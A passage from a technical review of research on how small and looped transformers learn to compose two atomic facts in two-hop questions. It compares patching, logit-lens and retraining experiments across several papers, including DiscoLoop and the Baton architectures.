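Another run omitted all the atomic facts used in two-hop questions but kept a separate set about the same entities. Early in training, the model could state some of the missing facts. It later lost this ability, even as its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions kept rising. Evidently, the model could not turn the internal representation it used for composition into a name.

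The bridge entity is not always readable before generalization starts. At an early checkpoint in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the model already assigned substantial probability to the correct answer before the bridge entity had clearly formed. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, saw something similar in a looped transformer that applied its four layers twice. While the model was still memorizing, it predicted answers without a reliably readable bridge entity. The bridge entity became readable later, and correct answers to unseen in-distribution questions followed at deeper layers.

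These results are consistent with the argument about atomic facts, which only requires Hay to become readable at some point up to the last layer. A model that is still memorizing doesn't need to produce it earlier. But the results mean that not every model starts by making the bridge entity readable in an early layer.

### Moving Hay into another question

Ye and colleagues trained their main model on a graph like the one in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, with the same φ of 7.2. They describe its training in three phases:

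1. **Memorization.** The model fits the training data but can answer almost no unseen questions.
2. **In-distribution generalization.** It learns to answer unseen in-distribution questions.
3. **Cross-distribution generalization.** It also learns to answer questions with an out-of-distribution first hop.

The third phase takes longer to arrive than the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reproduced all three phases. In a run of 3.5 million steps, accuracy passed 80% on questions whose first hop was out of distribution.

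Ye and colleagues tested when the model starts to use the bridge entity by moving the entity's hidden state into questions with different relations. They call this test cross-query semantic patching.

Suppose the model has learned these facts:

- Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in Showing and works at Orrin.
- Tove's boss is Ness, who works at Kelm.

The experimenter takes the middle-layer state at "spouse" from "Where was Russ's spouse born?" and puts it at "boss" in "Where does Tove's boss work?" If the model still answers "Kelm", it hasn't used the new state. If it answers "Orrin", it has used the state as a representation of Hay and looked up Hay's employer. Any other answer means the state changed the output but did not work as a representation of Hay. Ye and colleagues counted only answers like "Orrin" as successes.

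Patching could also produce "Orrin" if the saved state contained "Russ" and "spouse" side by side and the model had memorized where Russ's spouse works. This could happen quite often, because the training data at this φ contains around 38% of the possible two-hop questions. But in the memorization phase, when the model has memorized the answers to all those questions, patching almost never worked at any layer or position. In the later phases, it worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the later successes.

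The logit lens gave a very different picture of the memorization phase, when it could already read most bridge entities from the layer-5 state at the first relation. Ye and colleagues also placed that state in a randomly chosen question, let the remaining layers process it, and then read the result at the same position. They did both separately for bridge entities that the model reached through practised facts (those used in two-hop training examples) and through unpractised ones (those trained only on their own):

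| Bridge entity correctly read | Memorization | In-distribution generalization | Cross-distribution generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised fact, directly at layer 5 | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Practised fact, after the remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Unpractised fact, directly at layer 5 | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Unpractised fact, after the remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

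In the memorization phase, the model could turn almost all of these states into the right name but could not use them to answer new questions. Likewise, in the middle phase, the remaining layers recovered the right name for unpractised facts in 98.6% of cases, but the model still failed on two-hop questions that began with those facts.

Ye and colleagues conclude that readability does not explain when reasoning emerges, and that practised and unpractised facts do not differ significantly in readability in the middle phase. The readings taken after the remaining layers support this better than the direct readings, which differ by 17.5 percentage points. But even the lower direct reading, 81.3%, is far too high to explain why the model almost always fails to answer.

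Learning the atomic fact "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the upper layers to convert the state at "spouse" into the output "Hay". To answer the two-hop question, they have to bring that state to "birthplace" and find the fact that matches both Hay and "birthplace", which learning this atomic fact doesn't train them to do.

### Many versions of Hay become one

A typical entity in these graphs is the object of about 20 facts. The model can reach an entity such as Hay as Russ's spouse, as Pim's boss and in about 18 other ways. Each way produces its own hidden state, and these states may all decode to "Hay" even if they have little else in common.

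This is possible because the logit lens scores a state by how strongly it points in the direction that the model associates with a token. Let u be that direction for "Hay", as a vector of length 1, and suppose that two states are

x₁ = a·u + w₁ and x₂ = a·u + w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ contain whatever else the model has left in each state. If these remainders don't point towards another token, both states read as "Hay". But suppose that each remainder has length 2a and is perpendicular both to u and to the other remainder. The cosine similarity of the two states, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is then

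a² / (a² + 4a²) = 0.2.

States this different could disrupt the second lookup. If the model learned where Hay was born from a question about Russ's spouse, its upper layers may respond to x₁ but not to x₂, and it would then fail when the question is about Pim's boss. The more alike the states become, the more easily the model can use one state to look up a fact it learned to look up from another.

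Ye and colleagues tracked this by taking all the layer-5 states for an entity that came from practised facts and averaging them to get a center c. For n such states, their cohesion score is

cohesion = (1/n) Σ cos(xᵢ, c).

A high cohesion score means the states form a tight cluster. A separate alignment score compares states from unpractised facts with the cluster's center. Cohesion rose with accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions. Alignment rose later, with accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution first hop. Both scores followed the model's behavior much more closely than the logit lens did.

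Two measures can rise together without one causing the other. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a patching experiment that gives more direct evidence that similar states matter. The researchers took a two-hop question from the training set and replaced the state for its bridge entity with a state for the same entity from a different fact. In the running example, the state for Pim's boss would replace the state for Russ's spouse. Both represent Hay, so a model with a reusable representation should still answer "Showing". They also changed the state at the second relation so that it could not already contain the answer.

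Early in training, the model usually failed this test. Its success rate then rose along with its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions. When the replacement came from an unpractised fact, success rose later, along with accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution first hop. The upper layers became better at using any version of the bridge entity, including versions that had never led to a second hop in training.

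To generalize, the model needs a working second lookup as well as a tight cluster. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger transformer, on the same data, its cohesion score levelled off early, but its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions rose only gradually. In their small model, cohesion and accuracy had risen together, which made it look as if the clusters alone were responsible for generalization. The results from the larger model suggest that a stable representation of the bridge entity forms first and the ability to use it develops later, though this order alone does not show that one part depends on the other to form.

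The effect of clustering is easier to see in the cross-distribution phase, because the second lookup already works for practised facts by then. The model still has to bring the states from unpractised facts into the existing clusters. In both the small and the large model, accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution first hop closely followed the alignment score, even when the large model's results fluctuated.

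Whether this happens depends on the mix of facts. When 80% of the atomic facts were practised, the small model reached the cross-distribution phase. When only 50% or 30% were, both alignment and accuracy stayed low, although the ratio of two-hop examples to practised facts had not changed. The model also failed when the researchers removed the atomic statements of practised facts and kept only those of unpractised facts. Ye and colleagues think that states from unpractised facts need a well-established cluster to join. They call the resulting generalization illusory, since the model has not learned a general rule for turning atomic facts into first hops. That seems too harsh, because the model does reach the right answer through the bridge entity, even though its success depends heavily on the training data.

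### Does grokking create a new route?

The evidence so far suggests that the model switches from memorized answers to a route through the bridge entity. He et al. appear to disagree. They report that grokked and "non-grokked" models follow the same reasoning path, and argue that grokking adds facts to a path that already exists.

The non-grokked model is a separate model rather than an early checkpoint of the grokked one, which makes the comparison less direct. The non-grokked model learned faster because it trained on extra two-hop examples about the set-aside facts. Both models were looped transformers trained at φ = 18.

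In the model without the extra examples, He and colleagues saw three stages:

1. It fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, it came to retrieve the right bridge entity for questions made up entirely of set-aside facts.
3. It then learned to get from the bridge entity to the answer, which it did reliably only after about a million steps.

The model with the extra examples could do all of this within 300,000 steps, and whenever it answered such a question correctly, the logit lens also found the right bridge entity. At that point both models could find the bridge entity, but only the one with extra examples could reliably use it. This matches the order in the larger model that Ye and colleagues trained, which learned to find the bridge entity before it learned to use it.

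The logit lens can find a bridge entity that a model never uses, so He and colleagues' finding does not prove that the two models compute their answers in the same way. Their transfer test is stronger evidence. They created 2,000 new atomic facts by giving entities relations they did not have before. They then continued training both models on these facts, 8,000 of the old practised facts, and every two-hop question that those 8,000 facts allow. None of these questions used a new fact, so the models had to combine new facts with old ones without any training examples of doing so.

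Both models could do this right away when the new fact was the first hop. For example, if they learned that Ness's mentor is Hay, they could say where Ness's mentor was born. When the new fact was the second hop, they retrieved the right bridge entity but failed to answer. He and colleagues found that the models then needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. The two models did equally well, so grokking had not given one a more general skill than the other.

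The results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues mostly because the two teams compared different things. Wang and colleagues followed one ordinary transformer as it changed how it answered its training questions, which used only practised facts. He and colleagues compared two finished looped transformers and studied how set-aside facts become usable. They also chose a φ at which Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer had shown no delay on in-distribution questions. The route for practised facts may therefore have formed before the part of training that He and colleagues call grokking.

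The accounts do conflict if He and colleagues' claim applies to grokking in general. In Wang and colleagues' patching results, the route through the bridge entity had little influence when grokking began and much more afterwards, even though the answers stayed the same. Looped transformers can change in a similar way. The one Kohli and colleagues trained at φ = 7.2 first memorized answers without a reliably readable bridge entity, then learned to compose practised facts, and only later learned to compose the set-aside ones. The description from He and colleagues fits the last change much better than the earlier move away from memorization.

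## Facts that never serve as a second hop

An ordinary transformer can take a very long time to learn to chain practised facts, but it eventually does. It has not learned to use unpractised facts (those it sees only on their own) as the second hop, however long researchers have trained it.

In Wang and colleagues' main run, accuracy on questions made up of unpractised facts was still zero after 2 million steps. It was also zero at every other φ and graph size they tried. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports training the same kind of model on the same kind of data for 3.5 million steps, or about 46,000 passes through the data, compared with about 3,300 for Wang and colleagues. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second hop remained near chance.

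No finite training run can prove that a model will never learn something, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found is also a reason to expect permanent failure rather than a longer delay.

### Nothing rewards a second copy

Suppose that Hay is Russ's spouse, and that "Hay works at Orrin" appears in training only on its own. The model stores this fact in the lower layers, but to answer "Where does Russ's spouse work?" it would also need a copy in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing in training leads the model to store one there, since no training example uses the fact as a second hop.

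A second copy of "Hay works at Orrin" would not change the prediction loss on the training data and would probably increase the weight-decay penalty. But a second copy of a practised fact can replace about seven memorized answers on average at φ = 7.2, so training can favor building it, even if slowly.

Wang and colleagues also examined the lower layers on out-of-distribution questions. Using the logit lens, they could decode the bridge entity at the first relation's position and the second relation at its own position, just as they could for practised facts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that only the second lookup fails.

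The training data shows that Hay and Russ's spouse have the same birthplace, the same boss and so on, so a learner could infer that they also have the same employer. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) treats this kind of inference as the basis of two-hop generalization. In its experiments, a GPT-2 model needed repeated evidence that two parts of an input were interchangeable before it reliably treated them that way.

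Transformers do make this inference about Russ's spouse and Pim's boss, as they showed when they learned to compose without any atomic facts. There, the model looks up both people in the same layers and can use the same second lookup for both. But the model finds Hay's employer in the lower layers when a question names Hay directly, and has to find it in the upper layers when Hay is the bridge entity, so learning the fact in one set of layers doesn't change what the other set contains.

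### Comparing two facts instead of chaining them

If this explanation is right, unpractised facts should cause no trouble in a task where the model can look up both facts in the same layers. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparison questions. They made up 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes that could take one of 20 ordered values. Each atomic fact gave the value of one attribute for one entity, such as Russ's age. A comparison question consisted of an attribute and two entities, such as "age", "Russ" and "Tove", and the model had to say whether Russ was younger than Tove, older or the same age. A random 10% of the atomic facts appeared in training but were never used in a training comparison.

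The model again fitted its training data first and generalized much later. But this time it also learned to answer questions in which both facts were unpractised. Its circuit works like this:

1. At "Russ", the lower layers look up Russ's age, which the state encodes by layer 5.
2. At "Tove", the same layers look up Tove's age. In the finished circuit, this state does not depend on Russ.
3. Meanwhile, the state at "age" comes to encode the three possible answers.
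4. The upper layers compare the two ages and select the matching answer.

The two lookups don't depend on each other, so both can use the single copy of each fact in the lower layers. The upper layers need to store the order of the 20 values, which they learn from the practised questions, but nothing about Russ or Tove. When the lower layers retrieve an unpractised age, the upper layers receive a value they have compared many times before.

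The contrast rules out two other explanations for the failure in composition: that a fact stated only on its own can't be used in any other computation, and that an ordinary transformer can't apply a learned rule to such facts. The remaining explanation is that composition requires finishing one lookup before starting the other.

However, the tasks also differ in other ways. A comparison question has only three possible answers, and a model that always output "younger" would be right almost half the time. A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and change only a fact's role in it.

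### Which hop fails?

Ye and colleagues trained a model on two-hop examples in which some atomic facts could appear as the first hop but never as the second. If "Hay works at Orrin" was one of these facts, the model could still train on "In which city is Hay's employer based?", which uses it as the first hop. It could not train on "Where does Russ's spouse work?", because Hay is Russ's spouse and the question uses the fact as the second hop.

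They did this twice. In the first version, the model trained only on two-hop questions. No training example stated that Hay works at Orrin, so it isn't very surprising that the model failed to name Orrin. The second version is more informative because the training data also included all the atomic facts. The model still consistently failed when it needed an excluded fact as the second hop. Its performance on other questions did not suffer, even when those questions used the same facts as first hops. So a model can know a fact and have practice combining it with others, but still be unable to use it as a second hop.

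Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions could not reveal this, because both of their hops used unpractised facts. Testing the hops separately gives a more detailed picture of what ordinary transformers learn:

| First hop | Second hop | Wang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds late | Succeeds late | Succeeds late |
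| Unpractised | Practised | Not tested | Succeeds later still | Over 80% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Not tested | Fails | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | 0% | Fails | Near chance |

The results are consistent. Wang and colleagues' questions fail because their second hops are unpractised, which is enough to make any question fail. But their conclusion that transformers do not generalize out of distribution in composition is too broad, since an unpractised first hop can work. This fits their own explanation, because a first hop needs only the copy of a fact in the lower layers, and the model has that copy for every atomic fact.

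Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry in three-hop questions. Of the seven combinations with at least one unpractised fact, the model made significant progress only on the one where the first fact was unpractised and the other two were practised.

The success with first hops also shows that the argument from incentives is incomplete. No two-hop training example rewards the model for bringing the states from unpractised facts into the existing clusters either, yet the model does so. Ye and colleagues explain this as a side effect of training on atomic facts, which requires the model to produce the name "Hay" from all these states. The lack of a reward makes a second copy unlikely for second hops, and training apparently has no side effect that would create one anyway.

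*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* reports the same failure in a standard 8-layer transformer. Accuracy on its out-of-distribution questions never exceeded 1.2%, whether the model learned to predict every token or only the answers. This result is fairly weak support because the training data had only two sentences that used each practised fact in a two-hop chain. The model also correctly answered fewer than a third of the in-distribution questions, so it may have barely learned to compose facts.

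### What single facts teach the upper layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives a seemingly different explanation. It argues that the lower layers represent the bridge entity well, but the upper layers have learned to turn such representations into output instead of reasoning from them.

The evidence for the first half is the patching experiment in which states for Hay became interchangeable during training. As a control, the researchers replaced the state with random noise, and accuracy dropped, so the model relied on the information in that state and was not ignoring the swap.

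For the second half, they looked at what happens when the model answers a single fact. Given "Hay" and "works at", it has already found Orrin by layer 5, and the remaining layers only have to convert that state into the output "Orrin". To measure this, the researchers fitted one matrix W to many single facts, so that

h⁸ ≈ W h⁵,

where h⁵ and h⁸ are the states at the relation after layers 5 and 8. On facts that they had not used for the fit, the matrix predicted the final state almost perfectly. One fixed matrix cannot store thousands of separate facts, so the upper layers seem to do little more than translate the object into output form.

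The same fit was much worse at the second relation in two-hop questions. The paper treats this as evidence that the upper layers must combine information there non-linearly. They probably do, but the poor fit adds little evidence for it. If the circuit works as Wang and colleagues describe, the layer-5 state at the second relation does not yet contain anything about Hay, so no function of that state alone, linear or not, could predict the answer.

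The result for single facts is more useful because it explains why a model can train on "Hay works at Orrin" thousands of times without its upper layers learning to get from Hay to Orrin. The lower layers have always retrieved Orrin before the upper layers run.

### Is the fact missing, or do the upper layers misuse Hay?

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* says that the failure does not stem from missing knowledge. This does not contradict the storage explanation, because Wang and colleagues claimed only that the model's upper layers lack the fact.

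The upper layers can reason from bridge entities in general, because they do it correctly whenever the second hop is practised. The same model can answer where Russ's spouse was born but fail to answer where he or she works. The upper layers therefore lack something specific to the fact. If feed-forward layers store facts as keys and values, no key in the upper layers responds to Hay together with "works at". A missing fact and an inability to reason from Hay to Orrin are the same defect here. The two explanations are therefore mostly complementary, since one identifies what is missing and the other explains why training on single facts doesn't supply it.

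A retraining experiment in the paper supports this reading. After the model's 3.5 million training steps, the researchers collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation in training questions. They paired these states to represent each of the 2,000 unpractised facts. For "Hay works at Orrin", they fed the states for "Hay" and "works at" directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output "Orrin". They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities.

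After at most 7,750 extra steps, accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed before, even though it had still not seen any two-hop examples that used these facts. Adding the missing second lookup was enough to make much of the existing circuit work.

The two explanations differ, though, if the upper layers have the fact but need Hay in a different form. Another experiment in the same paper seems to have produced this situation. After each pass through the data, the researchers also trained the upper four layers on all the atomic facts, using the ordinary input embeddings of "Hay" and "works at" instead of states from the middle of the network. The upper layers then had a copy of every fact, but the copies worked from input embeddings.

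In a variant, the researchers removed the atomic facts from the ordinary training data and taught them to the lower and upper halves separately. The table compares both with the standard model and with a looped transformer whose upper and lower halves share their parameters:

| Training | Only first hop unpractised | Only second hop unpractised | Both unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Over 80% | Near chance | Near chance |
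| Upper half also trained on all facts | About 6% | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| Halves trained separately on all facts | 25% | High | 15% |
| Halves share parameters | 80% or 97% | 97% | 60% or 84% |

Giving the upper half its own copy almost completely solved the problem of unpractised second hops, as the storage explanation predicts, but only if the first hop was practised. When neither hop was practised, the model still failed 96% of the time, even though the upper layers had the fact they needed. According to the paper, the extra training pushed the model's states for Hay towards the input embedding of "Hay". This apparently did not happen for states that came from unpractised first hops, and the model lost most of its earlier ability to use them. In an ordinary transformer, a second copy is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the bridge entity also has to arrive in a form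 that the copy can use.

Venuto and Venuto repeated unpractised facts in a format that put them in the second-hop position, but this did not help unless practised facts appeared in the same format. Putting a fact in the right place in the input evidently doesn't guarantee that the model stores it in the right layers or connects it to its existing circuit.

### Using the same layers for both hops

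The looped transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* addresses both problems. Both hops can use the same stored facts, and the shared parameters make the model more likely to represent Hay the same way in both halves. It trained for about 1.2 million steps, roughly a third as many as the standard model.

The paper reports two figures for some question types, and the table includes both. The higher ones come from its main results, and the lower ones from its comparison with the other training methods. The paper does not explain the difference, although it reports that looped models with more layers generalize better. Even the lower figures are far above the standard model's near-chance accuracy when both hops are unpractised.

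The researchers compared the hidden state for Hay as a bridge entity after layer 5 with the state for the word "Hay" after layer 1, when Hay was the subject of a single fact. As expected, the two were more similar in the looped model, where the average cosine similarity was 0.81, than in the standard model, where it was about zero. This fits the finding that a second copy of a fact only helps if the bridge entity arrives in the right form, but it doesn't prove that the similarity causes the better results.

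On the natural-language questions from Wikidata5M, the paper's two looped models answered 74% and 79% correctly when only the second hop was unpractised, and 62% and 66% when both hops were. Guessing cannot explain these scores, because the researchers capped any one answer at 20% of the questions for a given pair of relations. They give no figures for an ordinary transformer on the same questions.

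## Sharing one store of facts between the two hops

Ordinary transformers may fail on second hops they weren't trained to make because their upper layers lack a copy of the fact. If so, the failure should disappear when both hops use the same layers.

### Running the same layers twice

Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the upper four layers of their 8-layer transformer the same parameters as the lower four. At φ = 12.6, this model learned to answer questions made up entirely of unpractised facts, on which the ordinary model's accuracy had stayed at zero. But its accuracy on these questions rose more slowly than on in-distribution ones, so a missing copy was probably not the only obstacle.

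Kohli and colleagues measured how long this takes in a looped transformer. Their model has a single block of four layers, f, which it applies R times:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, …, R − 1,

where h⁽⁰⁾ contains the input embeddings. Every version has the same number of parameters, and R = 1 gives an ordinary four-layer transformer. The data had the same size and the same φ of 7.2 as in Wang and colleagues' main experiment.

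With one loop, the model never learned to combine unpractised facts. It learned to after about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. Four loops take more computation per example than two, but the four-loop model still learned in fewer hours. An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation per example as the two-loop model, failed no matter how long it trained. Extra depth alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

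The four-loop model still needed 20 to 100 times as many passes through its training data to combine unpractised facts as it did to fit that data. It fitted the data in roughly 100 passes, and the paper says in one place that it could combine unpractised facts after 2,000 passes and in another that this took around 10,000.

Apart from its effect on storage, looping may also help by leaving room for the second lookup. Kohli and colleagues corrupted the "Russ" and "spouse" part of a question, restored the original hidden state at "spouse" at one depth at a time, and measured how much this recovered the right answer. In the ordinary 8-layer model, practised bridge entities were readable by layer 5, and restoring the state there affected the answer. Unpractised ones became readable only from layer 7, which leaves almost no room for a second lookup. In the looped model, restoring the state affected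 the answer at every layer of the first loop, and the second loop could still use all the stored facts.

Looping also gives the model more time to finish the first hop, so its success does not by itself show that the storage explanation is right. However, Ye and colleagues could read most unpractised bridge entities from layer 5 of an ordinary transformer, and their model eventually learned to use them whenever the second hop was practised, so late first hops are probably not the main cause of the failure.

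### A bridge entity in the wrong form

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test with two separate graphs. Each graph had 500 entities with 10 facts each, and the graphs shared 50 relations but no entities. The model trained on all 10,000 atomic facts from both graphs, but its 10,000 two-hop training questions were only about the first graph, which gives a φ of 2. The out-of-distribution questions were all about the second graph.

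If Russ and Hay belong to the second graph, the model never has to use Hay as a bridge entity during training. But in Wang and colleagues' graph, 95% of the facts are practised, so almost every entity is the bridge in some training question. A model trained on that graph may never have used "Hay works at Orrin" as a second hop, but it has practised using other facts about Hay that way.

After 3,000 passes through the data, a plain looped transformer with two loops answered every training question correctly. It answered 71.1% of unseen questions about the first graph but only 8.3% of those about the second. When Fu and colleagues read the model's predictions after the first loop, they found that it could already recall every atomic fact but answered only 8.8% of the two-hop training questions correctly. The model therefore did most of its two-hop reasoning in the second loop, as the design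 intended.

The first hop also worked. After the first loop, the state at "spouse" gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both graphs. But this state was not very similar to the embedding of the word "Hay", which is what the layers receive when they answer "Where does Hay work?" The average cosine similarity was 0.33 in the first graph and 0.27 in the second.

To test whether this mismatch caused the failure, the researchers changed the state x at "spouse" between the two loops:

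x′ = (1 − α)x + αe,

where e is the normalized embedding of the token that the state itself ranked highest. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it approached 100% on both graphs.

This is the most direct evidence that the form of the bridge entity matters. The researchers did not retrain the model, and the name they inserted was its own best guess. The model already had both facts, and its second loop could combine them once it received Hay in a familiar form.

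The cosine similarities don't fully explain the difference in accuracy, though, because they differ much less between the graphs than the accuracies do. Two-hop training may have taught the second loop to handle the unfamiliar states of bridge entities in the first graph, but it had no such training for the second.

### Adding the name back between loops

DiscoLoop makes this correction part of the model. Between loops, it adds a second signal to the state at every position:

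x′ = x + α · norm(Σ pᵥeᵥ),

where pᵥ is the probability that the state gives to token v, and eᵥ is that token's embedding. If the model is sure that the next token is "Hay", the sum is close to the embedding of "Hay". The original state remains, so the model keeps any information that a single name cannot express.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose sharply after about 500 passes through the data, exceeded 80% on both graphs, and ended close to 100%. An ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation stayed below 20% on the first graph and near zero on the second.

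Early in training, the model could answer almost all of its training questions after a single loop, which means that it had memorized the answers. Its first-loop accuracy on these questions then fell towards zero just as its accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply. The plain looped model went through the same change later and more gradually.

DiscoLoop also outperformed the plain looped model when the researchers wrote the facts as English sentences, such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie". DiscoLoop correctly answered about 95% of the questions about the second graph, while the plain looped model reached around 90% on the first graph but failed on the second. With three loops and questions that chained three facts, DiscoLoop correctly answered roughly 65% of the questions about the second graph, and the plain looped model almost none.

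The researchers also trained three 440-million-parameter language models on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model. They trained only one model of each type, so a difference this small is weak evidence that DiscoLoop is better. The benchmarks also don't isolate two-hop questions.

### When the second loop copies the first

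*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* could not reproduce DiscoLoop's main result. In 32 runs, including many with different settings, accuracy on the second graph never exceeded about 2%. The paper traces the failure to the signal that DiscoLoop adds at the last position of the question.

The signal added at "spouse" is the bridge entity, which the second loop needs. At the last position, the added signal is the first loop's prediction of the final answer. If the model has memorized the answers to its training questions, this prediction is correct on those questions, and the second loop only has to copy it. The model can then fit all its training data without learning to use the bridge entity.

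Two experiments support this diagnosis. When the researchers replaced the signal at the last position with the name of a wrong entity, the model gave that name in answer to 99% of training questions and all test questions. When they removed the signal from the last position and trained new models, accuracy on the second graph reached 97% and 100% in two runs. These models used the bridge entity, since swapping in a different one changed the answer to match in at least 94% of cases.

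The two papers agree that passing on the name of the bridge entity helps, but they disagree about whether the original form of DiscoLoop avoids the copying problem. Fu and colleagues do not give the model size or all the training settings for their synthetic experiments, so differences in these may explain the disagreement.

### Baton and its three conditions

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* introduces Baton, a family of looped transformers that pass on the name without allowing this kind of copying. The paper uses the two-graph world but writes the facts as sentences in a small language, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing". The model can then be trained to predict either only the answer or every word, as language models do.

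With either method, the plain looped transformer, the ordinary 8-layer transformer and DiscoLoop never got more than 1.2% of the questions about the second graph right.

Baton applies its four layers twice. Alongside its ordinary hidden state, each position has a slot that later positions can read. In the first loop, the slot contains the embedding of the word at that position. Between loops, the model replaces that embedding with the same probability-weighted average of embeddings that DiscoLoop uses. If the model predicts "Hay", the answer position can then read "Hay" from the slot almost as if the word had been in the sentence.

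The three versions differ in where the prediction comes from:

- Baton-H takes it from the ordinary hidden state.
- Baton-Q₀ takes it from an extra state that starts from the embedding of the word "is". After "Russ's spouse", this state can work out what would follow if the sentence continued with "is", which is "Hay". The extra state has no training target of its own.
- Baton-Q works in the same way but puts the name one position earlier, so that the following words are at the same distances from it as in a single-fact sentence.

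The table gives average accuracy on questions about the second graph, at its highest point and at the end of training:

| Version | Answers only: peak | Answers only: end | Every word: peak | Every word: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

The paper explains the differences with three conditions and tests each by changing one model.

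**Both hops must use the same computation that the model uses to recall single facts.** Baton-H violates this condition when it is trained on every word. In a two-hop sentence, the state that should produce "Hay" is instead trained to predict the next word, "birthplace". Removing only this training target raised peak accuracy on the second graph from 0% to 93% and final accuracy on the first graph from 3% to nearly 100%. The ordinary 8-layer transformer also violates the condition because its two hops use different layers.

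**The bridge entity must enter the second hop as its token embedding.** The plain looped transformer passes it on only as a hidden state. To test this, the researchers filled Baton-Q₀'s slot with the hidden state, rescaled to typical embedding size. When the model was trained only on answers, its peak accuracy on the second graph fell from 100% to 2%, although it still identified the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of cases. Accuracy on the first graph stayed above 90%, which fits the idea that two-hop practice can teach a model to use the bridge entity in an unfamiliar form.

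**The answer position must not be able to read an answer from the first loop.** DiscoLoop breaks this rule through the signal at its last position. Baton-Q breaks it in single-fact sentences, because moving the name one position earlier puts the answer where the second loop can copy it. When the researchers hid that slot, average final accuracy rose from 29% to 80%. Three of the four runs ended between 88% and 95%, but the fourth still fell from 97% to 44%.

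The researchers developed the conditions partly from the failures they explain, so those failures are not independent evidence for the conditions. The test of the second condition is more convincing because the researchers predicted its result before running it.

Baton-Q also shows how a model can lose the ability to chain facts while still answering questions about each fact correctly. When it trains on answers only, it gradually learns to answer single-fact questions about the second graph by copying from the slot. After 500 passes through the data, writing a different name into the slot changed 24% to 43% of these answers, depending on the run. By the end of training, it changed at least 98%. The single-fact answers no longer needed the second-loop lookup, and that lookup weakened, even though two-hop questions about the second graph depended on it. The first graph was unaffected because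 its two-hop questions kept training the lookup.

### Training on every word

Baton-Q₀ has no slot to copy from, yet its two-hop accuracy on the second graph still declines when it trains on every word. The first hop does not cause the decline. At the end of training, the model identified the right bridge entity for at least 86% of these two-hop questions in 17 of 18 runs, and it answered all single-fact questions about the second graph correctly. Writing the true bridge entity into the slot raised two-hop accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

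Most of the loss therefore happens in the second hop. To answer "Where does Russ's spouse work?", the model has to find Hay in the slot from the answer position, ignore the other words, and treat Hay as it would in a single-fact sentence. No training example about the second graph requires this. The model can do it at first because the parameters that handle the training examples also happen to handle these questions. Training can later change those parameters so that every training answer stays right but the model can no longer chain the two facts.

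The paper looked for the cause by separating what the model learns from words that it cannot predict with certainty. Suppose Tove's boss is Ness, and both belong to the first graph. After "Tove's boss's", any of Ness's ten relations could follow, but the training data contains only about two of them in this position on average. For each training word, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores splits into three parts:

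q − y = (q − p*) + (p* − p) + (p − y),

where q is the model's predicted distribution, y puts all the probability on the word that actually follows, p is how often each word follows in the training data, and p* treats all ten relations as equally likely. The last part is random variation between examples. The middle part pushes the model to memorize which relations happened to appear.

Replacing the actual word with the frequencies p as the training target removes the random part, and replacing it with p* removes the middle part too. The researchers tried both in Baton-Q₀, and also removed the target after "Tove's boss's" altogether:

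| Training target at uncertain positions | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Actual next word | 78% | 49% |
| Frequencies in the training data | 93% | 73% |
| Equal probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| Equal probabilities, no target after "Tove's boss's" | 100% | 99% |
| Actual next word, no target after "Tove's boss's" | 96% | 61% |
| None, with training on answers only | 99% | 99% |

Training on the frequencies, which removes the random variation, raised both the peak and the final accuracy on average. Training on equal probabilities, which also removes the pressure to memorize, raised neither any further, and accuracy still declined. That decline is caused by having to predict a relation immediately after a description of the bridge entity, though in ordinary training predicting other words also contributes. The paper does not establish how these predictions damage the second hop.

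Weight decay is not the sole cause either. The researchers continued four runs from pass 2,000 without it, and final accuracy was higher in three but 28 percentage points lower in the fourth. Freezing the learning rate or changing another optimizer setting did not reliably prevent the decline.

The contrast between the two training methods also depends on how the model represents word order. With rotary position embeddings, which encode positions inside the attention layers, Baton-Q₀ ended at 82% and Baton-H at 71% even when trained only on answers. A decline can therefore occur without training the model to predict every word.

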